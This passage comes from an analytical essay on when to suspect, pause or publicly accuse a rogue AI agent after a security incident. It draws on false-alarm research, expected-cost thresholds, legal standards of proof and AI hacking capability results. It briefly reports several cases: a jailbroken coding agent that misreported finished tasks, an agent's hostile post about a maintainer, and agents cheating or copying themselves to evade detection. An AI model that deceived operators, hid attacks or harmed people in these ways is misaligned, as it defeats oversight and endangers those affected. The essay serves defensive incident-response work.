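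These participants, too, knew little about the real figures. On average, they thought about 39% of warnings in their area were false, when the true average was about 87%. About 30% of them lived in counties where every warning over five years had been false. This limits what researchers could learn about the ratio from the surveys, because it could not have been higher in those counties.

The earlier studies that Lim and colleagues review disagree in much the same way. One found that false alarms and missed tornadoes both reduced trust in the National Weather Service. If that applies to AI incidents, a company that keeps quiet to protect its credibility may lose it anyway when people learn what it missed.

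The studies do not support the idea that people stop listening altogether, as they do in the fable. A moderate effect is plausible, because the casualty figures and one of the surveys suggest one, but the larger survey found no effect. All three studies compare different places and people. A better test would follow the same people before and after a false alarm.

### False alarms and misses in experiments

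Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of false alarms more easily. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students keep a drifting ball in place with a joystick while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge and reporting when it showed a failure. One group worked without help and another had an alarm that was always right. Two more groups had alarms that were wrong in 32 of 80 trials. One of these alarms gave only false alarms and the other only missed failures, and the students knew which kind of mistake to expect.

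Students who received false alarms were worse at telling failures from normal readings than both students whose alarm missed failures and students who had no alarm. But they kept responding to the alarm. They reported 93% of the failures it correctly announced and wrongly agreed with 35% of its false alarms.

Students whose alarm gave false alarms also did worse at controlling the ball than students with the perfect alarm, even when their own alarm was silent. Dixon and colleagues distinguish compliance (acting when an alarm sounds) from reliance (trusting its silence). False alarms damaged both, while misses seemed to damage only reliance. The students apparently kept checking the gauge themselves and had less attention left for the ball. Staff on a security team that has received many false alerts about AI agents may likewise recheck everything and fall behind on ordinary intrusions.

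But false alarms may not always damage trust more than misses do. In *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation*, Müller (2025) notes that most experiments comparing the two used difficult tasks, and that an earlier study with easily visible mistakes found that both had similar effects on trust. The stakes may matter too, since braking for nobody delays a train but failing to detect a person may kill them. In Müller's experiments, nothing influenced ratings of an AI more than where people stood in relation to the tracks, although she had told participants that the AI could not take this into account. The public might likewise forgive a developer more readily for pausing a harmless agent than for missing a dangerous one.

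### Applying this research to AI incidents

Security staff are the closest match to Dixon's students, because they deal with many alerts and often find out which ones were false. Public claims that a rogue AI caused a particular incident are likely to be much rarer than the warnings and alarms in these studies. The average participant in Lim's surveys lived in a county with about 13 tornado warnings in five years, and Dixon's students with the false-alarm-prone aid heard an alarm about every half minute. If public claims are that rare, trust would have less chance to decline gradually, but a single famous mistake might do more harm. We can't tell from the tornado research which effect would be stronger.

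Tornado warnings also have a clear outcome, usually within the hour. The cause of an AI incident may stay in dispute for months, and people who think the danger is exaggerated can count a doubtful case as another false alarm while those who are worried count it as a near miss. There may never be an agreed false alarm ratio for AI incidents, though people facing tornadoes did not know the ratio for their warnings either.

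Suspicion about motives is probably a bigger problem for warnings about AI than for forecasts. When Trainor and colleagues asked people to define a false alarm, 41% described a reasonable warning about something that then did not happen. Another 35% described a warning without good grounds, and some of this group thought forecasters had lied. Forecasters gain little from a false warning, but if an AI developer announces that its model has done something frightening, readers may suspect it of advertising how powerful the model is.

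Blaming AI wrongly does more harm if a true warning follows, because fewer companies may act on it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a false claim about a rogue AI reduces the share of companies that act on the next warning from 60% to 50%. If that warning is true and concerns 1,000 companies, 100 more of them will be unprotected. If no true warning ever comes, this harm never arises, but nobody can know that when making the false claim.

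### Three cases of doubtful attribution

People directed the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025, so the AI was not rogue even by Anthropic's account. Critics questioned how much of the work the AI had done. Murray (2025) set out their objections within days in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*. The most serious was that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as the attackers' tools and the computers they used, that let other organisations check whether the same group has attacked them.

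Murray also pointed out that the attackers had succeeded against only a few of about 30 targets, and that Claude Code had often claimed to have finished tasks when it had not. (The attackers had persuaded it to help by telling it that it was assisting authorised security testers.) He was wary of suggestions that the attackers had made Claude Code more reliable than usual. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face has since weakened that doubt. The complaint about missing indicators is unaffected because it does not depend on what AI can do.

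The campaign did not clearly cause any of the three harms, but it shows how they could arise. The reaction fell short of panic. Some experts urged organisations to invest in security immediately, and Murray, despite criticising the report, agreed that it was a timely reminder to do so. But without the indicators, a worried organisation could spend more on security and still not find out whether it had been a victim.

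Anthropic called the campaign "AI-orchestrated", which draws attention to the software and away from the people who chose the targets. Carro and Lagnado's results suggest that readers who know that people gave the orders will mostly blame those people, but readers who see only the headline may not know this. The report's main warning, that AI could do most of the work in an attack, was sound, but anyone who dismissed the report as exaggerated may have been slower to take the next one seriously.

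In a smaller case, in February 2026, an AI agent's account published a hostile blog post about a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, after he rejected the agent's code. Readers could not tell whether the agent had written the post on its own initiative, somebody had told it to, or a person was posing as an agent. The agent's operator later came forward.

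Once the operator admitted that he owned the agent, there was somebody to question, but his admission does not show who decided on the attack. If he had asked for it, the case would resemble the story in which a user orders the hacking. If he had only told the agent to contribute to software projects, it would be closer to the story in which the AI chooses the means. An operator has an obvious interest in giving the second account, so the agent's instructions and session logs would be better evidence than his word, provided that he had not edited them. While the operator was anonymous, the maintainer had no responsible person to ask for a correction, which is a harm even if the agent did act alone.

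People were already posing as machines in the eighteenth century, when the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, toured Europe with a human player hidden inside. Today an impostor only needs to open an account and say it belongs to an AI agent. He may want attention, or he may want to say something cruel without being held responsible. Some of the posts on the agents' forum may have come from such impostors, but Li's evidence is indirect and cannot confirm it.

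### Can an alarm be wrong without costing trust?

The best reply to these worries is that a false alarm need not reduce trust if it prompts only a check that takes little effort and somebody openly corrects it. Lees and Lee provide some of the strongest support, from a study of 64 drivers in a simulator. Some of the drivers had a collision warning system that sounded 17 times, though only five of the situations required them to act. The other 12 alarms came at random for one group, while for another they came when something on the road might have become dangerous, such as another vehicle parking, so the driver could see what had set them off.

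The two systems were equally inaccurate, but random alarms reduced drivers' trust and willingness to respond, while understandable ones encouraged both. An AI investigator can apply this by giving the reason for an alarm. If the booking company's managers explain that they paused the storage agent because it had opened the password file just before the first login, their staff can see that the pause was reasonable even if the agent turns out not to have caused the incident.

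Lim and colleagues' surveys offer some further support. After a false alarm, 58% of participants said they would be more likely to listen to future warnings and follow directions, although 44% said they would be more critical of future warnings. More than half said they would look for more information before deciding whether to act. That delay could be fatal when a tornado is minutes away, but checking is a good response to a warning about an AI agent if the information takes only minutes to find. Another reason to publish indicators of compromise with a warning is that they let people check it for themselves.

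People who run warning systems tend to neglect corrections. Trainor and colleagues noted that there was no official or informal procedure for telling the public that a tornado warning had been false, or why. Organisations that investigate AI incidents could publish what they first believed, what changed their minds and which precautions people can drop.

An open correction may reach fewer people than the original claim, and it may come too late for an employee who has already lost his job. Even a quick check takes attention, as Dixon's students found, so a hundred a day would take a lot of it. If the tornado survey by Trainor and colleagues is right, false alarms may also affect the behaviour of people who don't remember them, and a correction seems unlikely to help with that.

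A statement that claims no more than the evidence supports is easier to correct. When OpenAI came forward in July, Hugging Face had to drop its assumption that an attacker was behind the AI agents, but it could keep its finding that AI agents had carried out the intrusion. The booking company could tell its customers that the storage agent opened a file containing a password, that somebody or something then used the password, and that the agent is paused while the company investigates. All of this would still be true if a thief turned out to be responsible.

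## How much evidence is enough to act?

The booking company can sensibly pause its storage agent long before it knows whether the agent stole the password, because a needless pause does little harm and leaving a rogue agent running could do a great deal. The company can use simple algebra to work out how likely it must be that the agent is rogue before a given response is worth making.

Let *p* be the posterior probability that a rogue AI caused the incident. Let *F* be the cost of responding when something else was responsible (a false alarm), and let *M* be the cost of failing to respond when a rogue AI was responsible (a miss). Assume for now that correct decisions cost nothing extra. Anyone who responds then risks only a false alarm, with an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × *F*. Anyone who does nothing risks only a miss, with an expected cost of *p* × *M*. Responding is better when

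*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

which is the same as

*p* > *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*)

The right-hand side is the evidence threshold. It is 50% if the two errors are equally bad and 10% if a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm.

*Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) explains the reasoning behind this with the example of a man deciding whether the ice on a lake will bear his weight. For each action, he multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its probability and adds the results, then takes the action with the highest total. Jeffrey notes that in a choice between two actions, only the differences between their outcomes matter, so the assumption about correct decisions is easy to drop. If a pause costs $1,000 whether or not the agent is rogue, *F* is $1,000, and *M* is the damage that the pause would prevent minus $1,000.

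In odds form, responding is worthwhile when the posterior odds are greater than *F* ÷ *M*. By Bayes' rule, the evidence then has to be at least this strong:

required likelihood ratio = (*F* ÷ *M*) ÷ prior odds

If the prior odds of a rogue AI are 1 to 1,000 and a miss does as much harm as a false alarm, the evidence has to be 1,000 times as likely under a rogue AI as under an ordinary explanation to justify acting. If a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, the evidence only has to be 10 times as likely.

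### Three responses to the same evidence

The table applies the formula to three possible responses. It uses the earlier posterior of 9%, which came from prior odds of 1 to 1,000, and the costs are invented.

| Response | Costs | Threshold | Likelihood ratio needed | Worthwhile at 9%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the logs and pause the suspect system | *M* = 100*F* | About 1% | 10 | Yes |
| Privately warn an affected party | *M* = 20*F* | About 5% | 50 | Yes |
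| Publicly accuse a rogue AI | *F* = 9*M* | 90% | 9,000 | No |

If a needless pause is a loss of one unit, pausing has an expected loss of about 0.9 units, compared with 9 for leaving the system running. For the accusation, if a miss is a loss of one unit, accusing has an expected loss of about 8 units, compared with 0.09 for keeping quiet.

The cost of failing to act against a rogue agent depends heavily on which response the company holds back. If the booking company doesn't pause the agent, the agent may spend the night collecting more passwords. Once the company has paused it and warned everyone affected, waiting another week to make a public accusation does much less harm. The company can still make the accusation later, but a false one is harder to undo.

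Investigators need separate standards for concluding that an agent is rogue and for responding to the possibility. A manager who won't touch the agent until she believes it is rogue will leave it running when the probability is 9%, and also when it is 40%. A manager who pauses it at either probability should avoid implying that he has reached a verdict, since the agent probably isn't rogue. He could tell his staff that he expects to switch it back on.

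A company can publish evidence without accusing anyone. Rid and Buchanan (2014) argue in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* that publishing technical details helps other organisations defend themselves. They mention two reports by the security company Kaspersky, on the spying operations Miniduke and Icefog, that named neither a suspect nor a suspected country, yet the intruders still retreated. A company that has found a rogue agent's tools and accounts could likewise publish them at a threshold much lower than 90%.

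Which probability matters also depends on the response being considered. In the booking company's case, the most likely explanation after both clues was an attacker using AI agents. If that attacker was controlling the company's own agent, pausing the agent would help even though it isn't rogue. The company should therefore decide whether to pause it by adding up the probabilities of all the explanations in which the agent used the password. When deciding whether to cancel the password, it should include every explanation in which anyone or anything other than the engineer could use it.

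Companies can easily get *F* and *M* wrong by counting only their own losses. Suppose a pause would cost the booking company $10,000, and a miss would cost it $100,000 and its customers another $900,000. The company's threshold is about 9% if it ignores the customers' losses and about 1% if it includes them. *Humble Machines* (Knowles, Richards and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar problem in automated systems that decide on loans or welfare payments. The organisations that run them try to avoid the measurable cost of trusting dishonest applicants, and give too little weight to the harm of rejecting honest ones.

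*M* depends on what a rogue agent would do next if nobody responded, so it is also a mistake to base it on the damage so far. Rid and Buchanan observe that an organisation may ignore or only partly investigate an intrusion that did no obvious damage, because it has more incidents than investigators. That may be sensible for ordinary thieves, but a rogue agent that has done no obvious damage could still do harm later.

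### What waiting is worth

Besides responding or doing nothing, investigators can wait and look for more evidence. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the booking company is deciding whether to rebuild every server the storage agent touched. A needless rebuild would cost $200,000, while failing to rebuild after a rogue agent had left itself a way back in would cost $1,000,000. The threshold for rebuilding is about 17%, so at 9% the company should leave the servers alone. That decision still has an expected cost of about $91,000, because it is wrong in one case out of 11.

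Now suppose a specialist offers to examine the servers. She would find signs of a rogue agent in 90% of cases where there was one, and would wrongly report such signs in 5% of the others. If she reports signs, the probability that there was a rogue agent rises to about 64% and the company rebuilds. If she doesn't, it falls to about 1% and the company leaves the servers alone. Either decision could still be wrong, but the expected cost of those errors is about $18,000. The examination is therefore worth about $73,000 to the company, before her fee.

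Her report has this value only because it might change what the company does. The same report would be worth nothing by itself for deciding whether to make a public accusation, because even a positive result would leave the probability well below 90%. Before waiting for a piece of evidence, investigators should ask which decision it could change.

Waiting for the examination also costs money. If a rogue agent that is still running does $200,000 of damage a day, each day of delay costs about $18,000 on average at a probability of 9%. An examination that takes more than four days then isn't worth waiting for, even if the specialist charges nothing. Pausing the agent first would remove most of this cost, which is another reason to take cheap steps early.

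Extra time helps only if investigators use it to find new kinds of evidence. In 1998, American investigators discovered a long series of intrusions into government networks, which they named Moonlight Maze. According to Rid and Buchanan, the investigators began with the digital traces, then added intercepted communications and human sources, and searched old aerial and satellite images of suspected buildings for newly installed communications equipment. The evidence from outside the networks allowed them to attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

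Some evidence gets worse with time, as systems overwrite logs and people forget what they saw. Rid and Buchanan also warn that political decisions may come faster than a good investigation can. A decision to wait should therefore come with a deadline and a rule for what happens if there is no answer by then. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for its most severe alerts has both.

### A trial with simulated sensors

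*Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Abed, September 2026) compared several of these ways of deciding in a simulated oilfield with four wells and 15 instruments. A computer model predicted what the instruments should show. When a reading departed from the prediction, the cause could be a worn sensor, the weather or an attacker falsifying the data. A program estimated the probability of each cause and of normal operation. The simulation didn't include a rogue AI, but the problem was similar because an attack could look very much like an ordinary fault.

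Sending a maintenance crew carried a penalty of 1, in arbitrary units, if the sensor was worn and 50 if an attack was under way. Calling the security team carried a penalty of 8 for a worn sensor and 2 for an attack. Ignoring an attack carried a penalty of 60. The table gives the average penalty for five ways of deciding, first with the three causes and normal operation equally common, then with 88% of cases normal and 2% attacks.

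| Way of deciding | Equally common | 2% attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Name the likeliest cause and treat that | 8.80 | 1.34 |
| Send every alarm to the security team | 4.28 | 1.59 |
| Take the action with the lowest expected cost | 3.74 | 0.95 |
| The same, with the option of asking an analyst | 3.18 | 0.81 |
| The same, but deciding six hours after the alarm | 2.56 | 0.74 |

In the first column, naming the most likely cause cost about twice as much as sending everything to the security team. When the alarm sounded, 58% of attacks looked more like something harmless, so the operator treated them as harmless. This was a mistake because, if the only candidates are a worn sensor and an attack, calling the security team costs less than sending a maintenance crew once the probability of an attack exceeds about 13%. An operator who treats the most likely cause will still send the maintenance crew when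 that probability is 40%.

In the second column, where attacks were rare, most calls to the security team were wasted, and naming the likeliest cause led to slightly lower losses than sending everything to the team. An organisation can't conclude from this study that it should escalate every odd event, because whether it should depends on how common attacks are as well as how much harm a missed attack does.

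Deferring the decision helped in both columns. Asking an analyst carried a loss of 3 units for a worn sensor and 6 for an attack, since the analyst might fail to recognise the attack. If those are the only two possible causes, the choice with the lowest expected loss is maintenance when an attack is less than about 4% likely, the security team when it is more than about 56% likely, and the analyst anywhere in between. Knowles and colleagues recommend a similar middle range for automated decisions about people, with a human deciding the unclear cases, but they warn that it works only if the system's stated confidence is accurate. Waiting six hours after the alarm helped because the evidence improved, raising the share of attacks the program correctly identified from 42% to 73%.

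Aljumaily and colleagues chose the costs themselves without asking any operators, so they repeated the comparison with 144 combinations of costs and attack rates. One of the three methods based on expected cost always had the lowest cost, though sometimes by only a small margin. When a needless call to the security team cost 2 units, sending every alarm to the team cost 0.65 on average, compared with 0.61 for the best alternative.

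The simulation probably makes deferring a decision look better than it would be in practice. It put no penalty on waiting, and Aljumaily and colleagues calculate that deciding at once would be better if an attack in progress did more than about 0.23 to 0.50 units of damage an hour, which is less than 1% of the cost of missing it. An AI agent that works at several operations a second could easily do that much. The method with an analyst also sent 55% of abnormal cases to a human, and few security teams have time to review that many. However, the methods based on expected cost still performed best when analysts recognised only half of the attacks.

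When an attacker understood the computer model and kept the false readings consistent with it, the program raised an alarm in 45% of cases but identified an attack in only 2%. A rogue agent that tried to make its work look like a fault might be just as hard to identify. The program also blamed an attack for every alarm when the researchers moved it to a new simulated site without adjusting it. Adjusting the computer model to the new site mostly solved this, but all the sites came from the same simulator, and nobody has tried the method on real instruments.

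### Standards of proof

Courts have long required more evidence when the consequences are more serious. In most civil cases, a claim has to be more likely true than not, which is the threshold the formula gives if the two errors are equally bad. To convict someone of a crime, a court needs proof beyond reasonable doubt. Judges generally refuse to put a number on this, but the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that it was better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If this means that a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is about 91%.

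Saving the logs or pausing an agent should require less evidence than making a public accusation, just as the police can search a house with much less evidence than a court needs to convict its owner. Like a search warrant, these steps are not a finding of guilt.

Courts are also reluctant to rely on base rates alone. Suppose that one developer's agents were responsible for 600 of 1,000 suspicious logins at a website, and nobody can tell which. Each login is 60% likely to have come from those agents, so a court that looked only at the probability would hold the developer liable for all 1,000, including 400 that it had nothing to do with. Investigators should be just as reluctant to accuse a developer merely because its agents are often to blame. They can still ask the developer to check its logs on that basis, since it can easily clear itself.

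Governments that blame other states for cyberattacks also decide for themselves when an attribution is good enough to act on, according to Rid and Buchanan, who give no figure. ABC News reports that Rob Joyce of the US National Security Agency said the evidence had to pass an "extremely high bar" before the United States publicly blamed anyone. Rid and Buchanan recommend stating conclusions as estimates, because attribution is a matter of degree. They also expect uncertainty to grow as investigators move from how an intrusion worked to who ordered it and why. Investigators of AI incidents have the same difficulty with motive.

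Lin (2016) points out in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* that the kind of attribution someone needs depends on what they want to do. The booking company may be able to block an attack knowing only which machine it comes from, but to claim compensation it needs to know who was responsible for that machine.

Intelligence agencies and security companies often state their level of confidence in an attribution. Sophos' *Explanation of Confidence and Estimative Language*, which adapts an American government scale, says "high confidence" generally indicates consistent, high-quality reports from several sources. It also means the analysts have made few assumptions, have considered alternatives and think deception unlikely.

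The level of confidence describes the quality of the evidence and can't simply replace *p* in the formula. Investigators might estimate a probability of 9% after a thorough search of complete logs, or after ten minutes with half of them. The threshold for pausing the agent is the same in both cases, but more investigation is much more likely to change the second estimate, so waiting is more useful there. A useful report would therefore give both the probability and the level of confidence.

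A statement of confidence also doesn't let anyone else check the finding. According to *State Responsibility and Attribution of Cyber Intrusions After Tallinn 2.0*, two American government bodies announced on 7 October 2016 that the intelligence community was confident the Russian government was behind the hacking of the Democratic National Committee, but they gave no supporting evidence. If an AI developer announces with high confidence that its model did or did not go rogue, and publishes nothing else, outsiders likewise have to trust the developer's judgment.

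### Should the cost of an error affect what investigators conclude?

In the formula, the consequences of error affect what we should do but not the probability. Some philosophers think this separation is impossible. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argues that evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner concludes that if accepting hypotheses is part of a scientist's job, so is making value judgements. The philosopher Heather Douglas took a similar view in 2009. *Inductive Risk* quotes her advice that scientists should weigh the social and ethical consequences of error and "set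 burdens of proof accordingly".

Jeffrey accepts that the consequences of error matter but thinks they depend on the action being considered. Suppose that tests make it very probable that a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. That probability may be high enough to inoculate pet monkeys but not children. If the scientist simply accepts or rejects the batch, the answer will be wrong for either the vet or the doctor. Jeffrey would have the scientist give both of them the probability and let them decide.

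Rudner had already argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 9% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 9%, which also requires judging whether the evidence is good enough. Jeffrey replies that it isn't a scientist's job to accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. But he admits that his own view has serious, possibly fatal, difficulties. One is that it needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence supports hypotheses. Another is that scientists don't ordinarily assign probabilities to hypotheses. Physics textbooks, for example, state the laws of electromagnetism without giving a probability for each.

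Jeffrey's advice is the better starting point for investigating incidents. The same finding goes to the booking company, the agent's developer, other customers and perhaps the police, and a mistake would have different consequences for each of them. If the investigators report only that they found no rogue AI, because a 9% probability was too low to justify an accusation, another customer may keep running the same agent when it should have paused it.

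Adjusting the probability for the consequences of error can also lead people to count those consequences twice. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 0.5% chance that a rogue AI caused the incident, but reports 5% because a miss would be so serious. The manager who reads the report has already lowered her threshold for acting to 3% for the same reason. She acts on the report, although she would not have acted on an estimate of 0.5%.

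But Rudner is right that investigators can't avoid such judgements entirely. Somebody has to decide whether the server log is genuine, which reference class to use and when to stop looking for evidence. Each of these choices affects the 9% estimate, and a careful investigator will spend more time on them if an error could be disastrous. She can show how much they matter by reporting a range. If reasonable choices give anything from 3% to 20%, even the lowest figure is enough to justify pausing the agent, and even the highest is too low to justify a public accusation. Only the decision to give a private warning, which has a threshold of about 5%, depends on which choices are right.

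### When a miss would be catastrophic

The formula seems to lead to absurd decisions if a miss could be catastrophic. As *M* grows, the threshold *F* ÷ (*F* + *M*) approaches zero. If a rogue AI could do a billion times as much harm as a needless pause, the threshold is about one in a billion. The booking company would then have to pause its agents whenever a printer jammed, because nobody can be that sure a rogue AI wasn't the cause.

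Philosophers know this pattern from Pascal's wager, in which even a small chance that God exists justifies a religious life because the reward is so great. Jeffrey finds the same reasoning in Plato, where Socrates defends looking for knowledge even if it may be impossible to find. In Jeffrey's example, which uses numbers he made up for amusement, the search is worthwhile at a probability of only 0.001. Rudner considers a case where acting could have been catastrophic, asking how sure the Manhattan Project scientists had to be that the first atomic explosion would not set off an uncontrollable chain reaction. If that outcome had been infinitely bad, no evidence could have been enough.

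One could accept the conclusion and always guard against the worst case. Statisticians have a rule of this kind, called minimax, which minimises the greatest risk without using prior probabilities. Jeffrey calls it "an unprofitable extreme of caution" as a general rule, because it treats nature as an opponent that arranges the world to hurt us. He grants that maximum caution is sometimes right, but says that nobody had explained when. His criticism is weaker for an AI working against its operators, which might behave like an opponent, but the criticism still applies to the jammed printer.

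A more promising reply to the objection is that false alarms add up, but this works only when each false alarm makes the others more harmful. If 10,000 pauses a year cost $1,000 each, the total is $10 million, but the pauses are still worthwhile if each prevents more than $1,000 of expected harm. False alarms make each other worse when staff run out of time or, as some research on tornado warnings suggests, when people stop responding. A security team that can examine 20 alerts a day but tries to respond to 200 may overlook the one that matters.

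The cost of a false alarm then includes some risk of a catastrophe, so *F* grows along with *M*. Suppose each false alarm raises the chance of missing a real catastrophe by 1 in 10,000. *F* is then at least *M* ÷ 10,000, and the threshold can't fall below about 0.01%, however large *M* becomes. That would rule out reacting to the printer. Some responses also have catastrophic risks of their own, which make *F* enormous even if *M* is too. In the RAND exercise, for example, asking China for help could have been disastrous if China had been the attacker.

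A second reply is to limit the response to steps that people can reverse. When *F* is very small, a low threshold does little harm. The company can copy its logs many times with little downside, and it can switch a paused storage agent back on. But some steps are less reversible than they look. If a hospital pauses the agent that schedules its operations, restarting it won't undo a week's delay for patients. A pause that nobody remembers to review becomes a permanent shutdown, though managers can prevent this by setting a date on which the pause ends unless somebody finds a reason to extend it. Reversible steps may also be too weak. If a rogue agent has already copied itself to somebody else's computers, pausing the original won't stop the copy.

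The most useful reply is to ask how much one response would lower the risk. *M* should include only the harm that the response would prevent. Let *C* be the cost of the catastrophe, and let *r* be the amount by which the response would lower its probability if a rogue AI was responsible. Ignoring any smaller harms, *M* is *r* × *C* and the threshold becomes

*F* ÷ (*F* + *r* × *C*)

Suppose the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If the booking company's storage agent is rogue, pausing it might lower the probability of that catastrophe by only 1 in 100 million, because the agent has few abilities and many others like it are running elsewhere. *M* is then $10,000. If the pause costs $1,000, the threshold is about 9%. For a developer testing its most capable model, stopping a suspicious run might lower the probability by 1 in 10,000, making *M* $100 million. If stopping costs $1 million, the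 threshold is about 1%. The developer should act on weaker evidence than the booking company, even though its response costs a thousand times more.

These figures are invented, and nobody can measure a change of 1 in 100 million. Anyone worried enough can always suppose that the catastrophe is worse or that the response would do more to prevent it. One safeguard is to require evidence from the incident itself. A jammed printer has a likelihood ratio of about 1, so it barely changes the probability. The remaining risk may still justify permanent precautions, such as keeping passwords out of files and limiting what every agent can reach. But those precautions were just as worthwhile the day before the jam, and the jam is no reason for the company to pause its agents.

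## How should the evidence required change as AI grows more capable?

Several numbers decide whether responding to a possible rogue AI is worthwhile, and all of them can change as AI improves. Within a reference class, let *R* be the number of incidents that a rogue AI causes, *O* the number with an ordinary explanation, and *L* the likelihood ratio of the evidence. With *F* and *M* as before, the earlier rule is to respond when

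*L* × (*R* ÷ *O*) × (*M* ÷ *F*) > 1

More capable AI can increase *R*, because agents succeed at more of what they attempt, and *M*, because an agent left running can do more damage. Both are reasons to act on weaker evidence. But human attackers use the same technology, which increases *O*. Their use of it also reduces *L*, because traces that once suggested a rogue AI start to appear in ordinary attacks. If in one year *R* grows tenfold, *O* grows fivefold, *M* doubles and *L* for a typical clue falls by three quarters, the left-hand side stays the same.

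Capability alone doesn't determine *R*. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer's agents carry out 100,000 tasks a month. They try to break into someone else's system in 1 task in 1,000, and 1 attempt in 100 succeeds, so there is one incident a month. If a better model succeeds in half of its attempts, there are 50 incidents a month. If the developer also removes internet access from nine in ten tasks, the number falls to 5. If training then makes attempts ten times rarer, there is one incident every two months, which is half the original rate even though the agents are 50 times better at breaking in.

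AISI has made a change of this kind. Its agents had internet access in July 2026, but AISI withheld it when testing more capable models in November, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*.

A more capable agent may also have less reason to overreach, since it can finish more of its tasks honestly. Most of the tasks that OpenAI's agents discussed on their message board were ones that no model had solved. But if a task is impossible, a more capable agent has as much reason to cheat as a weaker one, and more ways to do it.

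### An illustration in three stages

For the private warning in the earlier table, a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, and the threshold is about 5%. Suppose a clue appears in 90% of incidents caused by a rogue AI and, at first, in 0.9% of ordinary incidents. As human attackers adopt the same agents, the share of ordinary incidents with the clue rises to 9% and then 45%. Rogue AI incidents also become more common over the same period.

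| Prior odds of a rogue AI | Likelihood ratio needed | The clue's likelihood ratio | Posterior with the clue | Incidents with the clue, per 1,000 ordinary incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 | 50 | 100 | 9% | 10 |
| 1 to 100 | 5 | 10 | 9% | 99 |
| 1 to 20 | 1 | 2 | 9% | 495 |

The likelihood ratio needed to justify a warning falls from 50 to 5 to 1. At the last stage the prior alone reaches the threshold, so the company would lose nothing on average by sending a warning after every incident. But the clue weakens as fast as the prior odds rise, so the probability that a rogue AI caused the incident, given the clue, stays at about 9% at all three stages.

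A company that warns somebody whenever it sees the clue sends about 10 warnings for every 1,000 ordinary incidents in the first stage and 495 in the last. At each stage, about ten in every eleven warnings are false alarms. If people who receive so many warnings start to ignore them, each false alarm does more harm. If that doubled *F*, the threshold would rise to about 9% and the warnings would barely be worth sending.

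Investigators would have better grounds to suspect a rogue AI in the later stages, but a public accusation, with its threshold of 90%, gets harder to justify. The required likelihood ratio falls from 9,000 in the first stage to 900 in the second and 180 in the third, but each clue also becomes weaker. Two independent clues with a ratio of 100 each are enough in the first stage. The second stage takes three clues with a ratio of 10 each, and the third takes eight with a ratio of 2 each, which few incidents leave.

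The posterior stays level only because the two changes cancel out with these numbers. If attackers adopted agents quickly and rogue incidents grew more slowly, the clue might have a likelihood ratio of 2 while the prior odds were still 1 to 100. The posterior would then be about 2%, too low for even a private warning.

### What had changed by December 2026

AISI measures hacking ability partly by the length of the tasks a model can complete, counted in the time a human expert would need. According to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI estimated in November 2025 that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 the estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, did better than either trend predicted. They also did too well for the test to measure them properly, since only six of its tasks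 would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time.

AISI also tests models on simulated company networks. In April, Mythos Preview was the first to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended one. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from a network with much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 of its runs that finished. GPT-5.6 Sol, which took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, failed every time.

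Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) describes several limits to these results. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had automatic defences but no security team, and a wrong setting let the models start further inside the network than AISI intended. AISI still considers the results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks by themselves, but he doesn't think the test proves that they could get past a capable security team.

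The harm from missing a rogue AI depends especially on how quickly it can attack. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. In July, AISI took three days to notice what its agents were doing. In three days, a rogue agent with GPT-6.2 Astra's abilities could take control of four such networks, one after another, if nobody was defending them.

Human attackers have become more capable too. JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints a November alert about ARTEX, a freely available program that directs AI agents through most stages of an intrusion. Attackers, some with very little expertise, have used it since at least August. In some intrusions, they went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The developer says he meant ARTEX only for authorised security testing, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting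 Framework ARTEX*. Researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet by early November, but IBTimes UK's *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using AI to Automate Attacks* notes that this count doesn't show how many were in criminal use.

Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that a shortage of skilled attackers has protected badly defended companies, because most weren't worth a skilled person's time. AI makes each attack cheaper, so more of these companies become worth attacking, which is a reason to expect many more attacks of this kind.

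Cheap hacking skills also weaken one of the clues preferred by the specialists Bollinger and colleagues interviewed, which is that the attacker used the skills of a state hacking team for a trivial goal. A criminal who can rent those skills for a few hundred dollars has less reason to save them for something valuable.

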